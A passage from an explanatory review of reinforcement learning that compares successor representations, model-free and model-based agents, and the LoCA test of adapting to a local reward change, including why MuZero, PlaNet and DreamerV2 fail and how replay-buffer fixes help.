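The same researchers also tested whether people might simply learn about new rewards faster than about new transitions. People moved through the rooms of a castle, and in one condition a large new reward appeared in a room that they could reach from a later choice but had previously avoided. Only a reward had changed, but the successor representation should still fail, because its predictions at the start assume that people will make the same later choice as before. People adjusted about as poorly as they did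 after a change in transitions, and less well than after an ordinary change in rewards. This result fits the use of stored predictions better than it fits slow learning about transitions.

Researchers are still testing this explanation. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, from October 2026, compares the choices of 130 low-risk drinkers with simulations of several algorithms. Some use successor representations, including one that makes predictions only for selected goals. Another is a planner that updates its reward estimates three times as fast as its transition estimates, which allows a fairer test of planning than a planner that learns both equally fast.

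Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, study how people learn to predict future states. Most earlier work assumed that people correct these predictions one step back at a time, and did not compare this with methods that carry a correction back over several steps. Kahn and colleagues use reaction times to track learning on every trial, whereas a revaluation test measures only the final choice.

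Stored predictions can also explain latent learning. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, simulated agents that explored a grid or a Tolman maze for 50 runs without reward. When the reward appeared, they learned the route faster than agents that had not explored, although they never planned step by step.

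In an older experiment by Karn and Munn, rats benefited more from exploring a maze if each run ended where food would later appear than if they explored for the same length of time but left from arbitrary places. An ideal planner with an accurate map of every step should do equally well after either kind of exploration. But a successor representation depends on the routes the animal usually takes, so runs that end at the future goal prepare the animal better. Menezes and colleagues found the same advantage in their simulated agents, though they gave the agents extra training on the goal location to represent the time that rats spent confined there.

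The successor representation is a kind of world model, since it predicts future states. But its predictions depend on the agent's policy, so it has the same weakness as the robot whose predictions were based on it continuing to go right. An animal that passes a devaluation test therefore knows more than how well its actions have worked in the past, but it may still be unable to adapt to a blocked path.

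### Planning-like behaviour from model-free training

The most surprising example is a recurrent neural network that Wang and colleagues trained on a version of the two-step task in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016). A recurrent network carries some of its internal activity from one step to the next, so it can respond to what happened earlier. They used a model-free training method, which adjusted the network's connections to make rewarded actions more likely, over many episodes with the same structure but different chances of reward.

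The researchers then applied the standard analysis and found that the network behaved like a planner. After winning through a rare transition, it tended to switch its first choice.

The network learns in two ways. Training slowly changes its connections, while its activity adapts quickly and keeps adapting after the connections stop changing. Because every episode had the same structure, training could build that structure into the connections, and the activity only had to track which screen was currently giving rewards. In 2018 Wang and colleagues proposed that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, learns this way. According to *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), their model also reproduced a range of other findings about the brain.

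The network might predict the consequences of each action internally, or it might infer which screen is better and apply a fixed rule, as Akam's more sophisticated agent does. We cannot tell which from its choices on this task, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their result allowed more than one interpretation. Richens and colleagues proved that a capable agent must contain a world model, but their proof doesn't resolve the question because it concerns agents that can pursue many different goals.

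### How could experiments separate these mechanisms?

Akam and colleagues propose changing the transitions during the two-step task, so that choosing A sometimes leads mostly to green and sometimes mostly to blue. A win on blue then no longer always favours the same next choice. A planner only has to keep its transition estimates up to date, whereas an agent with fixed rules would need separate rules for each combination of transitions and rewards, and would have to work out which one currently applied.

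This makes imitation harder but not impossible, because a recurrent network trained on such reversals could learn to handle them too. A stricter test would use a change the agent had never met in training, such as a new route or goal. Even then, a correct choice would rule out only the mechanisms that would have produced a wrong one. Both a planner and an agent that updates its stored predictions by replaying past experience could choose correctly.

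Some researchers who study animals use more careful language than "model-based". *Combined model-free and model-sensitive reinforcement learning in non-human primates* (Miranda, Malalasekera and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "model-sensitive", which leaves open how a monkey uses the task's structure.

Neural evidence can distinguish mechanisms that produce the same choices. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* describes a 2023 experiment in which animals had to notice when the better of two options changed. Improvement between sessions depended on changes in the connections between neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex. Learning within a session depended on the ongoing activity of neurons there. This supports the division between slow and fast learning in the model by Wang and colleagues, though it doesn't show whether the fast learning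 involves planning.

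## How can a learning algorithm be compared with the ideal?

Researchers can control everything a learning algorithm experiences, which they can't do with a rat or a person. Van Seijen and colleagues used this control to design the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test. They train an agent until it has mastered a task, let it observe that one reward has dropped, and check whether it behaves differently in places where it has seen nothing new. The reward drops only once, so the agent can't learn a fixed rule for handling repeated reversals, as it can in the two-step task.

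### Two goals and a one-way passage

The test needs an environment with two end states, T1 and T2, that lie far apart. In task A, the agent gets a reward of 4 for reaching T1 and 2 for reaching T2. In task B, the reward for T1 falls to 1, while the reward for T2 stays at 2. All other steps give no reward, and the agent's moves have the same effects in both tasks.

T1 lies inside a small area, the T1-zone, which an agent can enter through a one-way passage but can't leave before the run ends. An agent that starts inside can learn about the new reward at T1 but not about the rest of the environment. If the passage weren't one-way, the agent could leave the zone, and a model-free method could correct its estimates along the way.

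Researchers can add these features to many existing tasks. Van Seijen and colleagues adapted Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine must climb a hill. T1 is the hilltop, and T2 is the bottom of the valley, where the car has to be almost at rest. Near the top, every action pushes the car to the right, so it can't turn back. Wan and colleagues adapted Reacher, in which an agent moves a jointed arm to a target. If an action would move the arm out of the T1-zone, the arm stays where it is.

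### Why does one reward change the policy almost everywhere?

Van Seijen and colleagues first ran the test in a grid of 25 by 4 cells with γ = 0.97. A single row of 25 cells, with T1 just beyond the left end and T2 just beyond the right, is enough to show the effect. A robot in the middle cell has to cross 12 cells in either direction, so it reaches an end state on its 13th step and discounts the reward 12 times.

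| | Value of going to T1 | Value of going to T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task A | 4 × 0.97¹² = 2.78 | 2 × 0.97¹² = 1.39 |
| Task B | 1 × 0.97¹² = 0.69 | 2 × 0.97¹² = 1.39 |

From other cells, one end is nearer than the other. In both tasks the better reward is twice as large as the worse one, so it is worth choosing as long as the extra distance reduces it by less than half. If the better reward is k steps farther away, the condition is

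0.97ᵏ > ½

This holds for up to 22 extra steps, so the better reward is the best choice unless it is at least 23 steps farther away. The agent should therefore choose T1 from cells 1 to 24 in task A, and T2 from cells 2 to 25 in task B, except from any cells in the T1-zone. If we ignore the zone, the drop in one reward reverses the best move in 23 of the 25 cells.

The discount factor has to be close to 1 for this to work. With γ = 0.9, the robot would choose the better reward only if it were at most six steps farther away. It would then usually go to the nearer end in either task, and the drop would change its best move in only seven cells.

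### Three phases and a score

The original experiment has three phases:

1. The agent trains on task A until its estimates stop changing.
2. The reward at T1 drops to 1, and the agent trains on task B, but every run starts inside the T1-zone.
3. The agent continues to train on task B, now from starting points that let it explore the whole environment.

The agent gets no signal that the task has changed, and only its behaviour in phase 3 is scored. At regular intervals, the researchers pause its learning and start it about halfway between T1 and T2. In the grid, they ran ten such tests each time, without random exploration, and recorded the fraction in which the agent reached T2 within 40 steps, which they call the top-terminal fraction, f. An agent that still follows its old policy goes to T1 and scores 0. The ideal agent has already changed its policy by the end of phase 2, so it scores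 1 from the first evaluation.

The LoCA regret adds up the shortfall:

regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) × Δ

Here fᵢ is the fraction at the ith evaluation and Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations. Suppose the researchers evaluate an agent every 500 steps and get fractions of 0, 0.4 and 0.9, and 1 at every later evaluation. Its regret is (1 + 0.6 + 0.1) × 500 = 850.

This measure is in training steps, so it is the same as the lost training steps in earlier sections. The regret of algorithms such as UCRL2 is different because it is an amount of reward. The sum is finite only if the agent eventually learns to reach T2 every time. An agent that can't learn the task at all gets no score, as happened when van Seijen and colleagues tried PlaNet on Mountain Car.

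### The scores in the grid

Van Seijen and colleagues calculated each agent's regret twice, once when it learned task B without earlier training and once when it learned task B after phases 1 and 2. The table gives both in thousands of training steps. The versions with extra states have an irrelevant random variable added to their description of the environment.

| Agent | Without earlier training | LoCA regret |
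|---|---|---|
| **Value iteration on a learned model** | 7.29 | 0 |
| with a step size ten times smaller | 78.79 | 0 |
| with five times as many states | 32.98 | 0 |
| **One value update per step on a learned model** | 10.25 | 1.72 |
| with a step size ten times smaller | 84.83 | 1.87 |
| with ten times as many states | 85.61 | 15.67 |
| **Sarsa (multi-step)** | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| with a step size ten times smaller | 283.95 | 134.82 |
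| with twice as many states | 56.80 | 26.30 |
| **Q-learning** | 68.25 | 39.52 |
| **Model that predicts 1 step ahead** | 42.98 | 1.68 |
| **Model that predicts 2 steps ahead** | 40.25 | 24.87 |
| **Model that predicts 5 steps ahead** | 34.51 | 34.77 |

The agent that used value iteration scored zero in all three versions. A small step size or irrelevant states slowed its learning, but the experiment was designed to give it time to finish learning in phases 1 and 2, which don't count towards the score.

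The agent with one value update per step corrected only the value of its current state. In phase 2 it never left the T1-zone, so its values elsewhere were still those of task A when phase 3 began. It then had to visit the other states again, but using its model, it lost only about a ninth as many steps as Sarsa.

The last three agents used the same simple planning method and differed only in how far ahead their models predicted. Predictions of more than one step depended on how the agent had behaved earlier. Predicting two steps ahead instead of one raised the LoCA regret from 1,680 to 24,870 steps. With the five-step model, the agent gained nothing from its earlier training.

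### What does a regret above zero mean?

Van Seijen and colleagues presented the regret as an estimate of how far an agent is from ideal model-based behaviour, but Wan and colleagues, including van Seijen, later rejected this interpretation. In phase 2, an agent can learn the right policy only by applying what it learns near T1 to places it isn't visiting. In phase 3, it can visit the whole environment, so any ordinary learning method can learn the right policy by trial and error. A regret of zero shows that the agent had already adapted before phase 3, while a higher regret shows how quickly it relearned, which also depends on how it explores and represents the environment.

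The scores from 2020 support this objection. The agent with one value update per step and ten times as many states scored 15.67, slightly worse than Sarsa's 14.92, although it had learned a model and Sarsa had not. Sarsa's score rose to 134.82 when its step size was ten times smaller, which made it learn more slowly but did not make it less model-based. This version of Sarsa, which passes rewards back over many steps at once, also did much better than Q-learning, although neither has a model.

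Van Seijen and colleagues had proposed a second measure that partly corrects for such differences. They divided each agent's regret without earlier training by its LoCA regret, then divided the result by the same ratio for Q-learning. This measure separates Sarsa, which scores 1.17, from the one-update agent with extra states, which scores 3.16. But it has a similar flaw. The ordinary one-update agent scores 3.45, and the version with the smaller step size scores 26.27, mainly because it learned so slowly without earlier training.

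The regret also depends on details such as the 40-step limit and the area where the test runs start. If moves sometimes fail by chance, even an agent with the best possible policy may end up at T1 or run out of time. If this happened in 2% of its test runs, its regret would grow by 1,000 steps for every 50,000 steps of training, without limit.

There is also a theoretical reason to use a yes-or-no test. According to *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, planning and model-free learning differ in kind, not only in speed, after a local change, because a planner can choose correctly elsewhere without further training.

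### The pass-or-fail version

Wan and colleagues kept the two tasks and the T1-zone but moved the decisive evaluation to phase 2, where the agent still trains only inside the zone. The researchers periodically pause its learning, start it in places all over the environment, and compare its average total reward with that of the best policy. An agent is *adaptive* if it gets close to the best possible reward in both phases, and *non-adaptive* if it does so only in phase 1. The test does not classify agents that never master task A.

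Requiring the agent to do well in phase 1 prevents false passes. In Mountain Car, Wan and colleagues tested a version of Dyna that, when it explored little, did not do well in phase 1 but did well in phase 2. In most runs it seems to have learned to go only to T2, the worse goal in task A. T2 is the better goal in task B, so the agent did not need to change its behavior.

Phase 3 is now only an optional check. If an agent still does badly after long training on all of task B, it may be unable to learn that task, or its learning rate may have shrunk so far that it can't respond to any change. Simple adjustments might fix either problem, so doing badly here doesn't show that the agent's planning is at fault.

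Wan and colleagues tried the new version of the test in the same grid, but with a 25% chance that a move went in a random direction. Phase 1 lasted 100,000 steps and phase 2 lasted 50,000. Only one of the three agents with learned models passed. It had a one-step model and updated the value of one randomly chosen state at each step. Another agent with the same kind of model failed because it updated only the value of the state it was in. That planning method had come close to a perfect score in 2020, with a regret of 1.72, but in the old test the agent could correct its values by moving around in phase 3. In the new test it had to correct them without leaving the zone.

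The reward an agent earns in phase 2 doesn't measure its distance from the ideal either. Sarsa, which has no model, earned more than both model-based agents that failed. It kept going to T1 for a reward of 1, although going to T2 is worth twice as much from the middle of the grid. The other two mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing.

Only a result close to the best possible is therefore informative, but Wan and colleagues don't define exactly how close it has to be. When they chose settings for their agents, they required more than 80% of the best reward in Reacher and 90% in Mountain Car. An agent that has changed its policy in most places but not all could score above or below such a threshold.

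### Would stored predictions be enough?

An agent with a successor representation should mostly fail LoCA, even though it can pass an ordinary devaluation test and LoCA also changes only a reward. It should fail because its predictions assume that it will keep following its old policy. As Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) explain in *Predictive representations*, such predictions let an agent work out what a known policy is worth under new rewards, but not which policy is now best.

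In the row of 25 cells, the robot finishes phase 1 with a policy of going to T1 from almost everywhere. For the middle cell, it has stored a discounted prediction of 0.69 for reaching T1 and 0 for reaching T2. After phase 2 it knows that T1 gives only 1, so it calculates

V = 0.69 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 0.69

This is the correct value of continuing to go to T1. The reward of 2 at the other end doesn't affect this value, because the robot predicts that it will never get there.

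The robot can also compare its next moves, but this doesn't help. If it steps left, it expects to reach T1 on the 13th step. If it steps right, it expects to turn round afterwards and reach T1 on the 15th. Stepping left and stepping right were worth 2.78 and 2.61 in task A and are worth 0.69 and 0.65 in task B, so left still looks better.

The exception is cell 24. A step to the right takes the robot to cell 25, where its old policy was already to enter T2. The robot values moving right at 1.94 and moving left at 0.50, so it changes direction. This is the only one of the 23 cells where the best move has changed in which the robot chooses the new best move. Random exploration during training might add a few more cells near T2, from which the robot would sometimes have reached T2 by accident.

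Experiments with successor features, a more general form of the successor representation, fit this reasoning. Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a goal in a 10-by-10 grid. When they moved the goal and the starting point by one cell, the agent adapted quickly. When they moved the goal to a different corner, the agent reached the 200-step limit if it still chose 30% of its actions at random. It did well again when the goal returned to a place similar to the first. It could also handle new corners if it began exploring almost at random after each move, which let it learn new predictions. An agent in phase 2 of LoCA can't learn them this way, because it is confined to the T1-zone.

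A successor-representation agent could pass if it had stored predictions for several policies. If it had also learned a policy that goes to T2, it could value both policies with the new rewards, get 0.69 and 1.39 for the middle cell, and switch to the T2 policy. This method, called generalised policy improvement, gives a policy at least as good as every stored one if the stored predictions are accurate and cover the features that determine the new reward. However, *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that successor features can't directly produce the best policy for an arbitrary new reward. In LoCA, training on task A also gives the agent no reason to learn a policy that goes to T2.

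Such an agent could also pass by replaying old experience, so passing doesn't prove that an agent looks ahead one step at a time.

### What do both versions leave out?

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) describes LoCA as an analytical tool, not a benchmark. LoCA tests only whether an agent can use new information in places it hasn't recently visited, so an agent can pass and still be far from ideal in other ways.

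One of these is how much experience the algorithm needs. With these rewards and equally distant goals, a planner needs 5 observations to switch if its step size is 0.2, and 55 if it is 0.02. From cell 5, where T2 is 16 steps farther away than T1, the numbers rise to 12 and 128, because the planner's estimate of the reward at T1 has to fall to about 1.23 before it switches. If phase 2 lasted 50,000 steps, both planners would pass easily and have a LoCA regret of zero.

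The long phase 2 also lets an agent pass even if it plans slowly. The agent that passed in the grid updated one random value per step, so it updated each of the 100 cells about 500 times before the phase ended. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) found that agents which all passed differed greatly in how fast they adapted. The learning curves from phase 2 show these differences, so researchers could report how many steps an agent needs in that phase as well as whether it passes. Unlike the original regret, this number would measure only learning inside the T1-zone.

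The comparison also leaves out exploration, because the researchers put the agent where the reward has changed. An agent would probably notice this change without help, since the reward drops at the goal it already prefers.

LoCA experiments also provide little evidence about how agents adapt to changes in dynamics. Van Seijen and colleagues defined a local change broadly enough to include them, but only the reward changed in their experiments and those of Wan and colleagues. Alver and colleagues introduced two harder versions. The first adds random noise to every reward, so an agent with a large step size risks overreacting to a single observation. The second also makes the T1-zone slippery in phase 2.

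The slippery zone is a limited test of whether an agent can revise its predictions about movement, because the reward at T1 still drops from 4 to 1, which alone makes T2 the better goal. An agent that learned the new reward but ignored the slipping would still go to T2 from nearly everywhere outside the zone. A stricter version could keep the rewards at 4 and 2 and block the last step into T1. The agent would then have to use what it had learned about movement to change its policy, as a rat does when its usual path is blocked.

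Some researchers measure adaptation to changed dynamics directly. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) reports that an agent driving a real model car needed about 10,000 steps to adapt to a single change in how the car responded, and about 40,000 to adapt from a simulated car to the real one. These numbers measure how much experience the whole adaptation took, which LoCA doesn't. But they don't separate learning a better world model from relearning how to drive, so they can't show how well the agent used its model.

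Finally, each run in LoCA starts afresh, so nothing the agent does has lasting consequences. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, want agents that keep learning and revising their world model throughout a single uninterrupted life. They value LoCA for showing that an agent can learn a model and plan with it, yet fail to correct outdated predictions without losing those that are still true. But they consider a test with regular resets and one changed reward too narrow to establish that an agent can revise its world model in general.

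## Which learning algorithms adapt as the ideal would, and why do others fail?

In small worlds, an agent adapts to a local change if it learns a one-step model and uses it to update its values everywhere. MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2, the best-known agents with neural-network models, all failed the LoCA test in their original form. Researchers later got PlaNet and DreamerV2 to pass on simple tasks by changing which old experience the agents keep.

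### How the three agents learn and plan

DeepMind introduced MuZero in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). It turns each observation into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers, and learns how each action changes that state. Training corrects its predictions of the reward, value and policy by comparing them with real play over a few steps. It does not predict the next image. Before each move, MuZero searches a tree of possible continuations in its model and uses the value function to score the positions where the search stops.

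PlaNet also turns images into hidden states, but it trains its model to predict future observations and rewards. To choose an action, it samples many action sequences, keeps those with the highest predicted reward, and samples new ones similar to them. After several rounds, it takes the first action of the best sequence and plans again, as in model predictive control.

DreamerV2 has the same kind of model as PlaNet but does not search when it acts. Dreamer updates its world model on real sequences from its replay buffer, then starts imagined runs from the states in those sequences and uses the runs to improve its policy and value function (*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, 2025). The replay buffer therefore determines both what the model learns and where the imagined runs begin.

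### What the tests found

In 2020, Van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero on Mountain Car with two goals. The table gives its regret in thousands of training steps. K is the number of steps over which MuZero compared its predictions with real play. Noise is random variation in its preferences among first moves during search.

| Agent | Without earlier training | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | 12.55 | 7.30 |
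| MuZero, K = 3, noise 0.1 | 20.86 | 5.93 |
| MuZero, K = 3, noise 0.2 | 15.21 | 2.24 |
| MuZero, K = 3, noise 0.4 | 19.42 | 4.35 |
| MuZero, K = 5, noise 0.1 | 14.45 | 6.12 |
| MuZero, K = 5, noise 0.2 | 12.16 | 2.46 |
| MuZero, K = 5, noise 0.4 | 13.57 | 4.66 |

MuZero's best LoCA regret was less than a third of Sarsa's, although with those settings it learned the task more slowly from scratch. It evidently reused some of what it had learned, but it had not fully adapted when phase 3 began. With noise of 0.6 or more, MuZero did not learn the correct policy.

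PlaNet couldn't learn this task, probably because the car needs 80 to 120 steps to reach a goal. So in 2022, Wan and colleagues tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on Reacher. The agents saw a 64-by-64-pixel image of a jointed arm and two targets in opposite corners. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, and the agent earned a reward for each step it kept the arm's tip on a target.

One version of each agent kept all its experience. For the other version, the researchers emptied the replay buffer when the reward changed and refilled it with 50 runs of random actions, which gave the agent a hint that agents don't normally get in this test. Neither version of either agent adapted. The versions that kept all their experience also did badly in phase 3, when they could visit the whole environment again. Even after much longer training, DreamerV2 kept going to the worse target.

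### Planning that doesn't reach the rest of the world

Wan and colleagues identified four failure modes. Two of them explain why only one of their three simple agents with learned models adapted in the grid.

| The model predicts | Each step updates the value of | Adapts? |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | A random state | Yes |
| One step ahead | The current state | No |
| Two steps ahead | A random state | No |

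The second agent has the first failure mode, because it updates values only for its current state. Its values outside the T1-zone therefore remain those of the old task, even though its model contains the new reward.

MuZero has a similar weakness. It stores the value that its search calculates at each step of play, and later trains its value function towards these stored values. In the row of 25 cells, a record from the middle cell would have a value of 2.78, because T1 gave a reward of 4 when the agent made the record. After the change, the correct value is 1.39. In phase 2 the agent makes no new records outside the T1-zone, so every replay of the old record pulls the value back towards 2.78. Wan and colleagues believe this partly explains MuZero's poor result, but they did not test MuZero without the stored values.

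The third agent in the table updates values everywhere, but its model is policy-dependent, which is the second failure mode. It plans with

V(s) = max over a of [R₂(s,a) + γ² Σ P₂(s″|s,a)V(s″)]

where R₂ is the discounted reward predicted over two steps, and P₂ gives the probability of each state s″ after them. The agent chooses the best first action, but the second is whatever it usually did during training.

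Like the robot that nearly always went right, this agent expects its next move to undo any step in the unusual direction. Very little of T2's value therefore spreads towards the middle of the grid, however often the agent updates its values.

### Accurate only on familiar paths

MuZero's model predicts one step at a time and takes each action as an input, so in principle it can predict the results of action sequences the agent has never tried. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether it can. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For every possible sequence of four or eight actions, they compared the reward the model predicted with the reward the sequence would actually earn. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the larger its model's error tended to be.

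MuZero then searched without its learned policy as a guide, and with simulated runs in place of its value estimates, so that the result depended on the model. In Cart Pole this search worked to some extent, though much less well than the same search with the true dynamics. In Lunar Lander and Breakout it failed completely.

The guide has a strong effect on what MuZero considers. At each point in the search, it tries the action with the highest value of

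Q + c × π × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the action's average value so far, π is the probability the learned policy gives it, N is the number of visits to that point, n is the number of times that action has been tried there, and c is about 1.25. If two actions have equal Q and the policy gives the unusual one a probability of 1%, the search first tries it after about 100 simulations, but van Seijen and colleagues' MuZero mostly ran only 50 per move. Noise of 0.2 raises that probability to about 11% on average, and the search then tries the action after eight simulations. This may be why moderate noise helped on Mountain Car, though the noise affects only the first move of each simulated continuation.

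Removing the guide alone would not solve the problem, because the guide also keeps the search where the model is accurate. After phase 1 of LoCA, MuZero rarely goes to T2, so a plan to go there would rely on the least accurate part of its model. This is only an inference from the results of He et al., who did not change any rewards. Their agents used reanalyse, which repeats the search on old experience with the latest network. This should help with outdated stored values, but the old rewards stored with that experience would still be wrong.

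### Too much old data, or too little

Neural networks bring two further failure modes, which Wan and colleagues found by mapping the reward DreamerV2 predicted at each position of the arm. In the third failure mode, stale data in a large buffer interfere with learning from new observations. When the agent kept all its experience, it still overestimated the reward at T1 at the end of phase 2, and again at the end of phase 3. Old experience harms a world model when the world itself changes, but not when only the agent's policy does, since the world then still works as it did.

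When Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023, the prediction at T1 was about 2.5 instead of 1, so even a perfect planner would have kept going to T1 rather than to the other target, which was worth 2. A network trained to minimise its squared error predicts the average of conflicting records, and equal numbers of 4s and 1s average 2.5. The prediction falls below 2 only when new records of T1 outnumber old ones by more than two to one.

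Emptying the buffer let DreamerV2 predict the reward at T1 correctly, but made its predictions everywhere else completely wrong. It then trained only on data from the T1-zone, and fitting the network to those data overwrote what it had learned about other places. This fourth failure mode is called catastrophic forgetting.

An ordinary replay buffer cannot solve both problems because it discards records by age. The false records of T1 and the true records of T2 come from the same period, so a buffer small enough to discard the false ones quickly also discards the true ones.

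The agent can do well for a short period in between. In a grid task with 256 states, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues found that agents with the two largest buffers came close to the best possible reward early in phase 2 and then got worse. If the 300,000 records from phase 1 were spread evenly over the states, the 16 states in the T1-zone would account for 18,750 of them, and 37,500 new records would be enough to outnumber these two to one. The old data would then still make up 89% of the buffer, whereas by the end of phase 2 it made up 17%.

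Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues attribute the decline to the removal of old records. This can't be the whole explanation, since the largest buffer held all 1.8 million steps and never removed any. Alver and colleagues point to another cause, which is that the agent draws its training data at random, so the most common records dominate. In phase 2 the great majority of records come to be from the T1-zone, so the agent can keep useful data and still seldom train on them.

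Wan and colleagues tried to avoid the dilemma in Mountain Car with a neural-network version of Dyna. They varied the buffer size and, in some runs, drew half of each batch from steps that had earned a reward. The best version combined a large buffer with these extra rewarded steps, but it still didn't adapt. Reservoir sampling keeps a random selection of everything the agent has seen, including records that are no longer true. It also failed when Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tried it on the same task.

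### Keeping each lesson in its place

Wan and colleagues found one method that adapted in Mountain Car, adaptive linear Dyna. It describes the car's state with overlapping grids of tiles instead of using a neural network. The best version in the deterministic task used five grids of 14 by 14 tiles, laid over the car's position and speed with slightly different offsets. Each state falls into one tile per grid, so it activates only five of the 980 tiles. When the reward at the hilltop changes, the agent corrects the few numbers attached to the active tiles, and its predictions for the valley don't change.

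The agent updates its model directly from each new observation, so it doesn't need to replay old rewards. It keeps a list of states it has visited and draws from this list at random to decide where to update its values. A changed reward can't make the list outdated, because it contains only states. The list has to be long, because states from the T1-zone would soon fill a short one, and the agent would stop planning anywhere else.

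Adaptive linear Dyna came close to the best possible reward in phase 2, even when the car made a random move half the time. An earlier linear Dyna failed because it planned from states with a single active tile, which don't correspond to any real situation.

The tiles suit only small problems. A grid that divides each quantity into 14 parts has 196 tiles for two quantities but about 7.5 million for six. To handle camera images, the method would first need a compact description of the state, which neural networks usually supply.

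### Forgetting only what is nearby

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues solved the dilemma on several small tasks by changing how the buffer discards data. Their local-forgetting buffer removes an old record only when the agent adds a new one from nearly the same place:

1. Before the main training, the agent acts at random, and a network learns to place states close together if one action leads from one to the other, and far apart otherwise.
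2. When the agent makes a new record, it finds all stored records whose starting states lie within a set distance.
3. If there are already as many of these as the limit allows, it deletes the oldest.
4. It stores the new record.

In the grid task the limit is 100 records per state, so with 256 states the buffer holds at most 25,600. In phase 2, once the agent has stored 100 new records in each of the 16 states of the T1-zone, all the stale records are gone, while up to 24,000 records from the other states remain. Because every state has a similar number of records, random draws also cover the whole environment evenly.

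In the grid, a Dyna agent with the local-forgetting buffer adapted, but no agent with an ordinary buffer showed lasting adaptation. The best of the ordinary-buffer agents stored 1.8 million records, about 70 times as many as the local-forgetting agent. An ordinary buffer of 25,600 records failed too, so the improvement came from which records the agent kept. In Mountain Car, the local-forgetting buffer stored about 30,000 records instead of 4.5 million, and again only the agent that used it adapted.

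PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn from sequences of steps, so they needed a different version of the buffer. This version keeps a list of starting states from all over the environment and removes the oldest nearby states as before. When it removes a state, it also erases the reward recorded there but leaves the rest of the sequence intact. With this buffer, both agents adapted on Reacher. DreamerV2 also adapted when the targets moved from run to run, and on the original task it predicted a reward of about 1 at T1 while still predicting the reward of 2 at T2.

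This result suggests that the original fault lay in DreamerV2's data, since its way of planning was good enough for Reacher once the buffer was changed. The new buffer helped both the model and the planning, because imagined runs begin from states in the buffer and could now start all over the environment.

The evidence covers only changed rewards. If a new wall appeared, two states that used to be one action apart might now be far apart, but the agent never updates its measure of distance after the initial training. The version for PlaNet and DreamerV2 would also keep training on old movements, because it erases only rewards. The buffer ignores the action when it looks for nearby records, so an agent that keeps repeating one action in a place will gradually lose its records of other actions there.

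The tasks were easy in other respects too. Random actions explored them well enough for the method to learn which states are close together. On Reacher, the arm takes about 25 actions on average to reach a goal, and Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues warn that more distant goals might also require better planning. The simplest version of the method compares each new record with everything in the buffer, which would become slow if the buffer had to be large.

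### Separate models for separate places

In 2024 Alver and colleagues divided the model itself. Their agent first groups states by the rewards it finds in them. On the LoCA tasks it always formed three groups: T1, T2 and everywhere else. In the version that uses fewer computing resources, each group has its own list of records and its own part of the network for predicting rewards. When an unfamiliar reward appears in a group, the agent clears that group's list and retrains only that group's part of the network.

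Dyna, PlaNet and Dreamer agents with these partial models all adapted, and much faster than with the local-forgetting buffer. One version needed about as much memory and time as an ordinary agent, while another, with three complete models, needed three times as much for Dyna.

The method is fast partly because it suits the test. LoCA has two distinctive rewards and only one changes, so grouping states by reward isolates the change exactly. In a building where most rooms give no reward, those rooms would form one very large group, and a change in any of them would affect the whole group.

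The partial models also did well in the harder version of the test in which the T1-zone becomes slippery. The agent that needs less computation can't have learned about the slipping, because after a change it freezes every part of its model except the reward prediction it is correcting. It didn't need to learn this, because the lower reward alone made T2 the better goal.

### What about newer agents?

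As of December 2026, nobody appears to have tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 (a popular agent that plans short action sequences with a learned model) or later world-model agents on a local change of this kind and published the results. The most recent LoCA experiments, by Alver and colleagues, used a Dreamer agent with the settings from the earlier work on DreamerV2. We therefore don't know whether the newer agents would pass. They still learn from replay buffers, so they could face the same dilemma.

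Related experiments change the whole environment at once. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) trained DreamerV3 to make a simulated two-legged body walk, then doubled gravity or halved the strength of the body's motors. An agent that kept its old data and continued training never recovered. Another, which deleted all but its 10,000 most recent records, did much better from 30,000 to 90,000 frames after the change.

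| Change | Kept all data | Forgot old data |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | 256 | 459 |
| Motor strength halved | 173 | 467 |

In these runs the researcher triggered the deletion at the right moment. Yang also built a detector that watches the model's own prediction error. Every 100 frames it calculates how many standard deviations, z, the error lies above its recent average, and updates a running score:

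S = max(0, S + z − 0.5)

The alarm goes off when S exceeds 8. If the error stays three standard deviations too high, each check adds 2.5 to S, so the alarm goes off at the fourth check, after 400 frames. In three runs where gravity doubled, the alarm took between 200 and 1,000 frames to go off, and there were no false alarms before the change.

Deleting nearly all the old data makes sense when gravity changes, because those data are wrong everywhere. In LoCA, it would leave the agent with data from the T1-zone alone, which is the fourth failure mode. The size of the gravity change also mattered. When gravity rose by only half, the agent that kept its data recovered to a score of about 900, while the one that deleted old data reached about 716. All these results come from one task and three runs per condition, which shared the same initial training.

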